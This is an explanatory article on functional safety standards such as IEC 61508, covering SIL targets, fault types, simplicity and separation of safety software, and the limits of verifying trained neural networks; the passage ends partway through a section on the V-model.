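# How functional safety standards reduce risk from faults in computer-based systems, and their limits for components that learn from data

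## Functional safety, its standards and the kinds of fault they address

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In a chemical plant, for example, a pump may feed a pressure vessel while an ordinary controller holds the pressure at its working value. A separate sensor sends readings to a second controller, which shuts a valve on the feed line when the pressure passes a set limit, before the vessel can burst. This arrangement, called a trip, falls under functional safety because it protects people only if the sensor, the program and the valve all work when needed. The vessel's steel wall also protects people, but it is not part of functional safety because it only has to be thick enough.

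The vocabulary comes mostly from IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The vessel, pump and pipes are the equipment under control, which does the useful work and carries the hazard. Closing the valve at high pressure is a safety function, meaning an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. In a safe state, the hazard is absent or acceptably small; here, the feed is shut off and the pressure is below the limit. The sensor, the second controller and the valve make up the safety-related system. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a public draft for the third edition of the standard's first part, does not cover hazards from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock.

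A trip fails most obviously by doing nothing when the pressure rises. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls such omission a critical failure mode of any protection mechanism. It adds that other failure modes can also be dangerous, as can malfunctions in parts of the machine that have no protective role. For example, if the ordinary controller drives the pump too hard, it creates the demand that the trip has to meet.

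According to *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (2019), faults will always exist, and functional safety aims to keep operation safe when they appear, or at least to make any injuries less severe.

### Random and systematic faults

The standards are based on a distinction between two kinds of fault. Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, explained it in the ILO Encyclopaedia when the standard was still a draft numbered IEC 1508.

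A random hardware fault arises from physical wear or damage. Many degradation mechanisms run at different speeds in different components, so nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but engineers can estimate a fault rate from a large population of similar valves. Suppose a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours and repair what they find. A fault that appears between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck at a random moment is about λT/2. With one fault per million hours and a yearly test, this is roughly 0.004.

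A systematic fault is a mistake made during specification, design, coding, installation or a later change. By Bell's test, a fault is systematic if the circumstances that made the system fail once will make it fail every time they recur. Suppose a programmer entered the trip's pressure limit in the wrong unit. Every copy of the controller would have the same fault, so replacing one with a new copy would not remove it. Bell defines the category broadly, counting any failure of a safety-related system as systematic unless it comes from a random hardware failure.

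On this account, software has only systematic faults, because a program does not wear out. The same instructions, given the same inputs and internal state on sound hardware, produce the same result every time. Software failures can look random because the inputs that trigger a fault may arrive at unpredictable times, but the fault was there from the start. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protection systems for particle accelerators, therefore concludes that adding up the random failure rates of components cannot give the reliability of a system that contains software.

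Carrone's opening example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had different requirements. During the ascent, the program tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number that was too large to fit into a 16-bit signed integer. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed 72 milliseconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. The second unit could have protected the rocket against a failed circuit in the first, but not against a mistake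 in the software they shared. Engineers call the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause a common cause failure.

Whether the convention holds for machine learning is disputed. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) consider it untenable for most machine-learning methods, partly because a system that keeps learning in service no longer has a fixed and fully defined program. Such a system may fail because it has learned a wrong strategy, even without a programming error. A wrongly learned strategy would still count as systematic under Bell's catch-all definition. The more serious problem is practical, because the usual defences against systematic faults assume that someone can state what the program should do and then inspect how it does it.

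### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

How much protection a trip must provide depends on the risk of the equipment without it. Analysts first list the hazards. A common method is to apply guidewords such as "none", "too much" or "too late" to each intended function. For example, by applying "too much" to the feed, they can identify overpressure as a hazard. For each hazard, they then estimate how often harm would occur and how severe it would be, and compare the result with a tolerable risk.

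That last figure has no technical derivation. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, observes that the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk by reference to the current values of society, without explaining who accepts the risk. When Ladkin wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people went on driving, so the definitions, read literally, make those roads safe. The objection is fair, and it matters because the numerical targets depend on the judgement of what risk is tolerable.

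If the risk is too high, designers first try to change the equipment, for example by fitting a pump too weak to burst the vessel, and then repeat the analysis. A protection mechanism is the second choice and a warning sign the last. If the protection is electronic or programmable, IEC 61508 applies to it, and each safety requirement must specify both what the function does and how dependably it must do it. The required dependability is given as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4.

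An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Without the trip, the pressure would reach bursting point once in ten years. The plant's owners and regulator will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The average probability that the trip fails when needed, PFD for short, must then satisfy

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \le \frac{F_{\text{tolerable}}}{F_{\text{demand}}} = \frac{1/5000}{1/10} = 0.002$$

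which is a risk reduction by a factor of 500 and falls in the band for SIL 2. If a mechanical relief valve already copes with nine such events in ten, the trip faces only one in a hundred years, the permitted probability rises to 0.02, and SIL 1 is enough. The second calculation holds only if the relief valve and the trip fail independently. Many analysts use qualitative categories of severity and exposure instead of frequencies, but the path is similar: a set of risk parameters leads to a SIL, and the SIL leads to a set of measures.

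The standard sets targets on two scales. A low-demand function, such as the trip, is needed at most once a year, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. A function that is needed more often, or continuously, has a target rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
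|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

Carrone describes the hourly targets as more demanding by a factor of 10,000. Most of that difference comes from measuring failures per hour instead of per demand. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that is needed once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 has about 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. These two figures are the upper limits of the per-demand and hourly bands for SIL 4. The hourly targets are still severe, since the upper limit for SIL 3 in continuous operation corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years.

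A SIL applies to a complete safety function, so a supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 controller" is using the term loosely. To show that a design reaches its SIL, engineers must meet three conditions. The calculated probability of dangerous hardware failure must fall within the band for that SIL. The architecture must have enough redundancy or self-diagnosis. Each element must also have sufficient systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for confidence that its developers have adequately avoided or controlled systematic faults. In the simple case, the function's SIL can be no higher than the lowest grade among its elements.

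That last condition brings in software, for which the numbers in the table mean something different. For a valve, engineers can estimate the band from field data. For a program, Carrone argues, the SIL defines the rigour of the development process, with stricter methods at higher levels. Those methods rest on value judgements about what a reasonable claim would need. Following them faithfully does not guarantee the failure rate, and nobody could prove that a program had achieved it. Bell made a similar admission about the draft, writing that no method of quantifying the failure probability of complex systems with software had been widely accepted, and that assurance had therefore come to rely on procedures.

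### The lifecycle and the family of standards

The procedures were a response to poor experience. Companies began to hand safety functions to computers in the 1980s, and Bell reports that early reviews found badly planned introductions, inadequate safety requirements, weak software validation, documents that did not match the plant as built, and doubts about the competence of the people in charge. Bell also cites an analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator. In 60% of them, or about twenty, the cause of failure was built in before the system went into use. The percentage deserves little weight because the numbers are small and investigators chose the incidents because something had gone wrong. The analysis does show that addressing only worn-out parts would have missed many of these causes.

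IEC 61508 prescribes a safety lifecycle, a fixed sequence of 16 phases. The first five run from the concept of the equipment through hazard and risk analysis to the allocation of safety requirements among its parts. In the next three, developers plan the system's operation, validation and installation, well before it exists. They then specify and build the safety-related systems and any other risk reduction measures, install them, and check the result against the requirements. The last phases cover operation and repair, modification, and disposal. A modification sends the work back to whichever earlier phase it affects. For the trip, a later decision to run the vessel at higher pressure reopens the hazard analysis, even if only one number changes in the software. Ladkin sees the scheme as useful mainly for auditing. Any company that follows the standard must be able to divide its development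 in the prescribed way and document it, so an assessor can check that no necessary activity is missing.

The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a "horizontal" standard, one that applies to a technology wherever people use it, while "vertical" standards cover single domains. Much of its purpose is to help committees write vertical standards, but developers can apply it directly in sectors that have none.

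The standard for cars is ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It has its own scale of Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, as explained in the trade article *Taking the Speed Bumps Out of the ISO 26262 Functional Safety Certification* (Power Systems Design). On railways, EN 50128 covers software for control and protection, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems, and a newer software standard, EN 50716, dates from 2023. IEC 61511 covers refineries, chemical works and other process plants, so it would normally apply to the vessel's trip. Machinery has two overlapping standards. IEC 62061 keeps the SILs, while ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e. Power Systems Design equates the highest of these with SIL 3.

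Aircraft software has its own document, DO-178C, from the American body RTCA. It is formally guidance, but certification authorities treat it as a standard. DO-178C does not use SILs and instead grades software by the severity of the aircraft failure the software could contribute to.

ISO 21448, another standard for road vehicles, covers risks that all of these standards leave out. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, describes them as unreasonable risks from functional insufficiencies, performance limits or foreseeable misuse, even when no part of the system has failed. For example, a camera may work as built but still be unable to detect a pedestrian in fog.

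### Three strategies and the standards' own pair

The requirements in these documents fill many hundreds of pages, but most serve one of three strategies: keeping the system simple, developing it in ways that prevent and expose errors, and adding protection that works when faults remain. This grouping is an interpretation, as the standards themselves are written in terms of avoiding and controlling faults.

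Bell described two approaches for the draft IEC 1508, fault avoidance and fault tolerance. Avoidance means taking care to keep faults out of the system. It is modelled on quality assurance, which involves planning the safety objectives, measuring progress against the plan, and correcting deviations. Design reviews are a typical technique, and tables grade other techniques by SIL. Tolerance means designing the system to withstand specified faults, but not necessarily others. In Bell's example, a protection system checks itself and, if it finds a fault, operates a second switch that shuts the equipment down. That design might survive some failures of its output card but not a failure of its input card.

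The second strategy, careful development, corresponds to avoidance, and the third, added protection, corresponds to tolerance or control. Bell's scheme does not list simplicity separately, but simplicity contributes to both. A small program has fewer places for mistakes, and reviewers are more likely to find them. A simple device also tends to fail in known ways, which makes its failures easier to control, so the draft relaxed its fault-tolerance requirements for less complex, well-proven systems.

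The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, includes all three ideas, though in separate places. It says that a relatively simple safety-related system is likely to be easier to justify, that each phase of conventional development is meant to prevent, detect and remove errors close to their source, and that a defensive architecture manages the remaining risks. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) instead names four pillars of technical measures: inherently safe design, safety margins, safe failure and protective measures. Its advice on inherently safe design in machine learning, to choose models simple enough for people to interpret, is close to the first idea, simplicity. But it places the development process of IEC 61508 among the protective measures, while the three-part reading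 separates the development process from protective measures.

Protection has to cope with systematic faults as well as random ones, because development leaves residual faults, meaning here any faults still present after development and testing (ISO 26262 also uses the term in a narrower hardware sense). Bell regards systematic faults, together with common cause failures, as the limiting factor on safety integrity. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) comes close to a simpler division, with avoidance for systematic faults and control for random ones. In that paper, development rules aim at error-free hardware and software, while safety measures handle the random hardware faults that no one can fully avoid.

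The usual answer is diversity, which means doing the same job by different means so that one mistake is less likely to defeat every channel. A plant might use two controllers from different makers, programmed by different teams. Bell reported doubts about this for software, because most mistakes lie in the specification. If the specification sets the pressure limit above the vessel's bursting pressure, both controllers will follow it and close the valve too late.

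## Keeping safety-related systems simple, and why trained models resist it

Simplicity leaves fewer places for mistakes and can let engineers work out everything a system will do, including what happens when a part fails.

A machine guard made of relays (electrically operated switches) might have ten on-off inputs from door contacts and stop buttons. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At ten seconds each, a technician can try them all in under three hours and compare every result with a table of required outputs. If the circuit has ten relays and each can stick open or closed, there are 20 possible single faults. Repeating the whole test with each fault in turn takes 20,480 trials, which is tedious by hand but easy in a simulation. Each relay that holds its position after its input has gone doubles the number of states, so the number stays manageable only if there are few such relays.

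This method is wholly impractical for camera images. A black-and-white image of just 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible versions, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, considers a more realistic colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 2²⁴ possible colours for each pixel. The number of possible images of this kind has about 1.9 million digits.

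Ordinary programs also have too many inputs for anyone to test one by one. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), written by regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, gives this as the reason testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability of a computer-based system. Engineers reduce the number of tests by using the program's structure to find inputs it treats alike. For software, simplicity mostly means that a reader can see which inputs these are. The trip on the pressure vessel may read the pressure as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 values, but its program only compares that number with a limit. A reviewer who reads the comparison can see that every value below the limit leads to one action and every value above it to the other. Three tests, just below the limit, at it and just above it,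 can then stand for all the rest.

### How the standards reward simple devices

The relay guard fits IEC 61508's category of low-complexity safety-related systems. A system is in this category if the failure modes of every component are well defined and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves under fault conditions. Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, which reproduces guidance from the IEC, gives the example of a set of limit switches that cut the power to a motor through heavy-duty switches called contactors, possibly with relays in between.

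Developers of a low-complexity safety-related system may skip some of IEC 61508's requirements if dependable field experience gives enough confidence in the system's safety integrity. They must choose and justify these omissions themselves, and Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* describes the conditions as very restrictive. The likely reasoning, given in *Unpacking IEC 61508* from the chip maker Analog Devices, is that if engineers already know all the failure modes and their effects, the process that produced the device probably does not matter much. The same article reports finding no definition of low complexity in any standard that seems right, so the boundary remains a matter of judgement.

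The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out a simplified method for designing and validating relay interlocks in *Proposal for requirements for low complexity safety related systems*. Its researchers compared the SILs from the simplified rules with calculated ones for 18 example circuits and found that the rules were consistent with the target failure rates. They worked on paper, using conservative generic failure data. The result supports the claim that engineers can assess simple circuits with less work, but it is not evidence about accidents.

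The standard also sorts hardware elements into two types, A and B, and sets stricter requirements for Type B, the more complex one. In the final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1999), an element is Type A if all its components have well-defined failure modes, engineers can completely determine its behaviour under fault conditions, and field data support the claimed failure rates. Any other element is Type B. The definition of low complexity includes only the first two conditions. PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal devices, gives microprocessor-based devices and custom chips as examples of Type B, so practically anything that runs software falls into this type.

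The type then determines how much redundancy or self-diagnosis an element needs. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults that the element can survive and still do its job: 0 for a single sensor, 1 for a pair in which either sensor is enough. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of failures that are either harmless or detected:

$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\lambda_{S} + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{S} + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

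Here λ_S is the rate of failures towards the safe state, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that self-diagnosis detects, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that it misses. Together they cap the SIL that designers may claim:

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, with fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B, with fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 / SIL 2 / SIL 3 | not allowed / SIL 1 / SIL 2 |
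| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 / SIL 3 / SIL 4 | SIL 1 / SIL 2 / SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 / SIL 4 / SIL 4 | SIL 2 / SIL 3 / SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 / SIL 4 / SIL 4 | SIL 3 / SIL 4 / SIL 4 |

Suppose the pressure trip must reach SIL 2, and that of every 100 failures of its sensor, 50 are safe, 20 are dangerous but detected by self-diagnosis, and 30 are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is then 70%. A Type A sensor with these figures may be used alone. With a Type B sensor, the designers must either add a second sensor or improve the diagnostics until they detect 40 of the 50 dangerous failures.

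The standard includes the table even though the calculated probability of failure should, in theory, make it unnecessary. Analog Devices explains that this is because reliability predictions are notoriously unreliable and systematic failures are generally hard to quantify. IEC accepted that the cap would sometimes be lower than the SIL a purely mathematical approach would give. The fraction is a crude measure, however. If the designers of the Type B sensor added parts that contributed another 200 safe failures, the fraction would also rise to 90%, even though the same 30 hidden dangerous failures would remain.

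### Keeping the safety program separate and small

The two types apply to hardware. In software, the main way to keep a safety function simple is to separate it from everything else. Even the 1999 draft contains a warning that spare functions, capacity or performance can harm safety if they make a subsystem too complicated and nothing guards against them acting unintentionally. The nuclear regulators apply the same idea to ready-made software, whose buyer must verify that no unrequired function can start up and disturb the required ones.

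Suppose the second controller on the pressure vessel also logs data and draws the operator's screen. A fault in the logging could then prevent the trip, so an assessor has to treat all the software as safety-related unless the designers can show that its parts do not interfere with each other. In *Safety-critical software in machinery applications*, a 2011 report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Malm, Vuori and colleagues describe how to show this for programs that share a processor. The argument has to cover interference through both memory and timing.

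No program may change another program's data in memory. The processor hardware can block writes outside a permitted area, or engineers can show through rigorous code analysis that no such writes occur. Programs sometimes have to exchange data, for example when the operator enters a new setting on the screen. The screen program should then call a dedicated function that checks the value before storing it, because writing directly to a shared variable would let a bad value through.

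No program may use so much processor time, or hold a shared device for so long, that another program misses its deadline. In an example from Malm and colleagues, the scheduler starts the safety process every 500 milliseconds and lets it run for up to 200. Other programs run only in the remaining time. If the logging program enters an endless loop, the safety process still starts on schedule. The designers must know the longest time the safety process can take, which is much easier to establish for a short program with few branches.

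All this analysis costs money, and separate hardware can avoid much of it. Malm and colleagues consider shared hardware more economical for mass-produced machines, because copying software costs little. For a one-off plant, a dedicated computer may cost less than the extra development. For the next edition of the standard, the IEC's 2025 committee draft of the software part includes an annex on non-interference within a single computer. The draft also includes guidance on tailoring the lifecycle to how much freedom a product gives its users, from fixed functions that they can only configure to open ones that they program.

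Rules on structure keep the number of paths through the safety program small. A program with twenty independent yes-no branches in a row has 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. If programmers divide it into four modules with five branches each, testers have 4 × 2⁵ = 128 paths to cover, provided that the modules affect one another only through interfaces that a reviewer can check. ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, therefore has additional requirements for performance levels c to e that include limits on module size and defined interfaces.

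Other rules restrict ordinary features of programming languages. Programmers of safety software often keep to a subset of a language, such as MISRA C. Its rules exclude constructs whose effect the definition of C leaves open, since two compilers could turn such constructs into programs that behave differently. IEC 61508 also recommends limits on three common techniques, more strongly at higher SILs:

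- Recursion, in which a function calls itself, uses more memory the deeper the calls go, and the depth may depend on the input.
- A program that uses dynamic memory requests space while it runs. A request can fail after months of service because the free memory has run out or has broken up into pieces that are too small.
- An interrupt suspends the program to deal with an event. One interrupt can arrive at 1,001 points in a stretch of 1,000 instructions, and two different interrupts can arrive in about a million arrangements.

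The standard sets no numerical limit on a program's complexity. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 desirable software properties, including "simplicity and understandability". Developers are supposed to achieve all of them by following the lifecycle, which has more than 200 relevant requirements.

### Evidence on size and defects

Malm and colleagues support their advice to keep safety code small with statistics on defects. Small programs have as few as 0.09 defects per function point (a measure of how much a program does) at delivery, and very large programs have as many as 2.39. Developers remove about 95% of the defects in a small program before delivery, but only about 75% in programs of more than 100,000 function points. If these figures describe the same programs, the developers of the small ones made about 1.8 mistakes per function point and those of the large ones about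 9.6. The 26-fold difference in delivered defects would then come about equally from making more mistakes and from missing a larger share of them. One would expect both if larger programs are harder to understand.

The numbers are second-hand, taken from industry surveys that Capers Jones, an American software consultant, published in 2008 and 2010. The 2008 survey drew on projects in 24 countries. Malm and colleagues warn that defects are hard to count and that the values are estimates. They also write that defects grow exponentially with size, but the two ends of a range are not enough to show that the growth is exponential.

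A more serious limit of the comparison is its scale. Malm and colleagues convert one function point to about 150 lines of code, so 100,000 function points are about 15 million lines. A pressure trip might need a few thousand. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a safety program of 4,000 lines is worse than one of 2,000. Very large programs also differ in other ways, such as the number of people who work on them, and most of the defects would never hurt anyone. The figures make the strategy plausible but don't measure its effect on safety.

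Adding code can also increase safety. Malm and colleagues acknowledge that self-diagnosis and monitoring can be complex and increase the number of defects, but consider them necessary in safety-critical software because they make it safer overall. One reason is that a computer in a hazardous plant can check critical components far more often than people can (Brazendale, 1995). With only a yearly test, the trip's valve had a chance of about 0.004 of being stuck at a random moment. If the controller moves the valve slightly once a day, and this reveals 90% of the faults, the chance falls to about 0.0005. The additional code is worth having unless its own defects make the trip fail in about four of every 1,000 demands.

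Leaving out a function can be a mistake. The nuclear regulators want unneeded functions kept from interfering, but they also require buyers of ready-made software to verify that leaving a function unused does no harm, since it might provide useful diagnostics.

Some additions are harder to judge. Malm and colleagues describe a machine with one controller for hydraulics and another for logging. A monitor checks for regular "heartbeat" messages from the hydraulics controller and, if they stop, switches the other controller from logging to the safety function. IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of arrangement at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but Malm and colleagues observe that it adds considerable complexity, and that an overwhelming increase in complexity may be an acceptable reason to leave it out. Whether such a mechanism prevents more failures than it causes depends on its details, and engineers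 can find out only if it is simple enough to analyse.

### Trained networks and the usual rules

A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters.

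The program that carries out these steps is usually very simple. It has a few nested loops, does the same multiplications every time, and needs no recursion or dynamic memory, so its running time and memory use are easy to bound. It could pass every rule on code structure described above. As Forsberg and colleagues point out, a network that no longer learns in service is also deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output.

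Rules on code do not cover a neural network's weights, which determine what the network does. The nuclear regulators' document does cover them in principle, because its definition of software includes all data that determine the calculations, and the regulators state that their positions remain applicable to machine learning. Somebody would then have to review the weights. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters. Reading them at one per second would take more than four years without a break, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because a single weight, unlike a pressure limit, has no meaning on its own.

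The reviewer of a trained model also cannot divide the work in the way that reduced a million paths to 128. A conventional program for detecting people might have one module that finds outlines and another that estimates heights, and testers could check each against its own requirement. Training does not produce such a division by itself. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error in the final answer, so a neuron may contribute to many different judgements, and a change to one weight may affect any of them.

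Trained models can have hidden dependencies. The National Academies describe a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Nobody had written any code about snow, so a code review would not have revealed the problem. According to Mattiuzzo and colleagues, designers of neural-network systems have often been unable to explain satisfactorily why their systems behaved as they did, even after the event.

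The trip needed only three tests because a reviewer could see that it treated all pressures on one side of the limit alike. A reviewer can't read a network this way, and similar inputs may produce very different outputs. Forsberg and colleagues note that changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier fail completely. They conclude that a network's function can only be described statistically.

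A huge number of possible inputs does not seem to be enough on its own to make the usual methods fail. Mattiuzzo and colleagues say that proven methods can handle a machine whose conventional software combines images from three optical sensors into a three-dimensional picture of a danger zone, and stops the machine when an object enters. This software also has far too many possible inputs to test, but its developers decided what each stage should compute, such as the distance to a surface, and testers can check that stage. The usual methods fail for a trained network because it has both a huge number of possible inputs and no such intermediate requirements.

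### How far formal verification reaches

Where people cannot read the weights, a computer may still be able to prove something about them. Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Much of the research concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. For an image *x* of class *c*, with a permitted change of ε in each pixel value and with *f* giving the network's score for each class, the tool has to prove

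$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x') > f_k(x') \ \text{ for every } k \ne c$$

Many tools for verifying neural networks calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Consider a network that adds the outputs of two neurons. One outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the tool has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the first bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits the problem into positive and negative values of *x*. In each half, one neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1, which completes the proof. With 300 such neurons, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to separate, so a tool succeeds only if its bounds are tight enough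 to prove most of them at once.

An annual competition tracks what the tools can attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The 2026 round, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems about 553 networks. These are some of the benchmarks:

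| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a small drone | 275 | 6 | The drone stays stable within a stated region |
| Advising aircraft on avoiding collisions | about 13,000 | 5 | Scores for the possible manoeuvres obey stated rules |
| Classifying small colour images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The answer survives tiny changes to the pixels |
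| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | The command stays close to a simple formula |
| Planning power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Generating road images with a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The distance estimated from the image stays near the one requested |

VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, is also on the list, with 18 problems. Its inclusion qualifies the National Academies' 2025 judgement that formal methods do not scale to large deep networks. However, being listed only means that someone has posed a question about the network, and Ladner and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem despite significant efforts.

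The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The road-image networks are among the largest, but each problem varies only five numbers within small ranges, and a tool can divide such a space into smaller boxes. Problems for image classifiers vary thousands of inputs at once. The vision transformers in these problems, networks that weigh parts of an image against one another, have only two or three layers, and one standard component was replaced to make verification easier. The permitted change is one brightness step in 255. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only changes of that size to the selected images, and these models classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

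The results are most meaningful when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state a requirement for a range of encounters, such as those where the other aircraft is far away and slower. Proving such a requirement comes close to the exhaustive analysis of the relay guard. The proof may still rest on assumptions about the world outside the network. In the drone benchmark, a second small network approximates the physics of flight, so a proof of stability applies only indirectly to a real drone.

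For images, the main difficulty is stating the property. As the National Academies observe, nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car. The taxiing benchmark partly avoids this difficulty by reusing a combined network from earlier research. One part of the network generates runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and the other part steers using those images. The tool can then analyse four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

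A proof may also fail to hold on the machine, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Results very close to a limit may therefore change with the hardware or the software version. Ladner and colleagues had to fix one version of the software as the reference for checking claimed violations. The tools can also be wrong, and the organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one.

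Verification can work against good structure. One benchmark in the 2026 round comes from a database index that originally used a tree of networks, with the first selecting which of the others to use. The tree was inconvenient or impossible for verification tools to handle, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

### Learned models that are simple enough

Some learned components are decision trees rather than large neural networks. A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-no questions, such as whether a reading exceeds a threshold set during training. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, from the German occupational safety commission KAN and the federal institute BAuA, give the example of one used as an anomaly detector in an aluminium die-casting plant. Sensors measure pressure, temperature and other safety-related values, and the control system shuts the plant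 down if any value leaves its permitted range. The anomaly detector sits above this system and triggers a safe stop when it finds a fault in the sensors, the network or the hardware.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues hold that developers can build, verify and validate this detector with recognised methods of software quality management, because people can interpret the tree and it does not learn during operation. The argument is sound for a small tree. If every path has at most six questions, the tree has at most 64 endpoints, each of which is a rule that an engineer can read. Together these rules cover every possible input, so the reviewer again knows which inputs the program treats alike, even though an algorithm chose the thresholds.

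The example is an illustration and includes no data on how well such a detector performs. According to the paper, the detector allows the plant to have less redundancy without any loss of safety integrity, but if the tree misses a sensor fault, fewer other devices are left to catch it. Reading all 64 rules shows what the detector will do, but engineers still need evidence that the rules recognise the faults that matter.

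The decision tree must also be small. A tree with twenty questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints, and Mattiuzzo and colleagues say that traditional methods of evaluation can fail on highly complex trees. The die-casting detector can stay small because its inputs are a few measurements that engineers already understand. A camera's output is pixels, and no short list of thresholds on pixel values will distinguish a person from a coat on a hook.

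## Development methods that prevent and expose errors

Even a short program can contain a mistake, and a program that follows its specification exactly will still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. The standards therefore divide development into steps, each with a result that somebody else can check, and recommend techniques for each step.

### One requirement through the V-model

The usual picture of these steps is the V-model. On the left arm, engineers turn a safety requirement into increasingly detailed specifications until they reach the code at the bottom. On the right arm, they test larger and larger parts of the system, each against the specification at the same height on the left. IEC 61508 allows any lifecycle in principle but illustrates only the V-model (Lüth, 2025, *Legal Requirements*, lecture at the University of Bremen).

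The requirement for the pressure trip might begin as "close the valve within two seconds of high pressure". Suppose the vessel works at 10 bar and bursts at 16 bar, and a runaway pump raises the pressure by 1 bar per second. The vessel then bursts six seconds after the pump control fails. Engineers call this interval the process safety time. If the limit for high pressure is 12 bar, the pressure reaches it after two seconds, which leaves four seconds before the vessel bursts. A trip that closes the valve within two seconds is therefore fast enough.

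The engineers who write the safety requirement still have to decide whether "close" means start closing or finish closing, what happens if the sensor sends no reading, and who may reopen the valve. According to Malm and colleagues, the usual mistake at this step is to leave out a requirement. A missing requirement is also hard to find later, because the final tests compare the system with the same incomplete specification.

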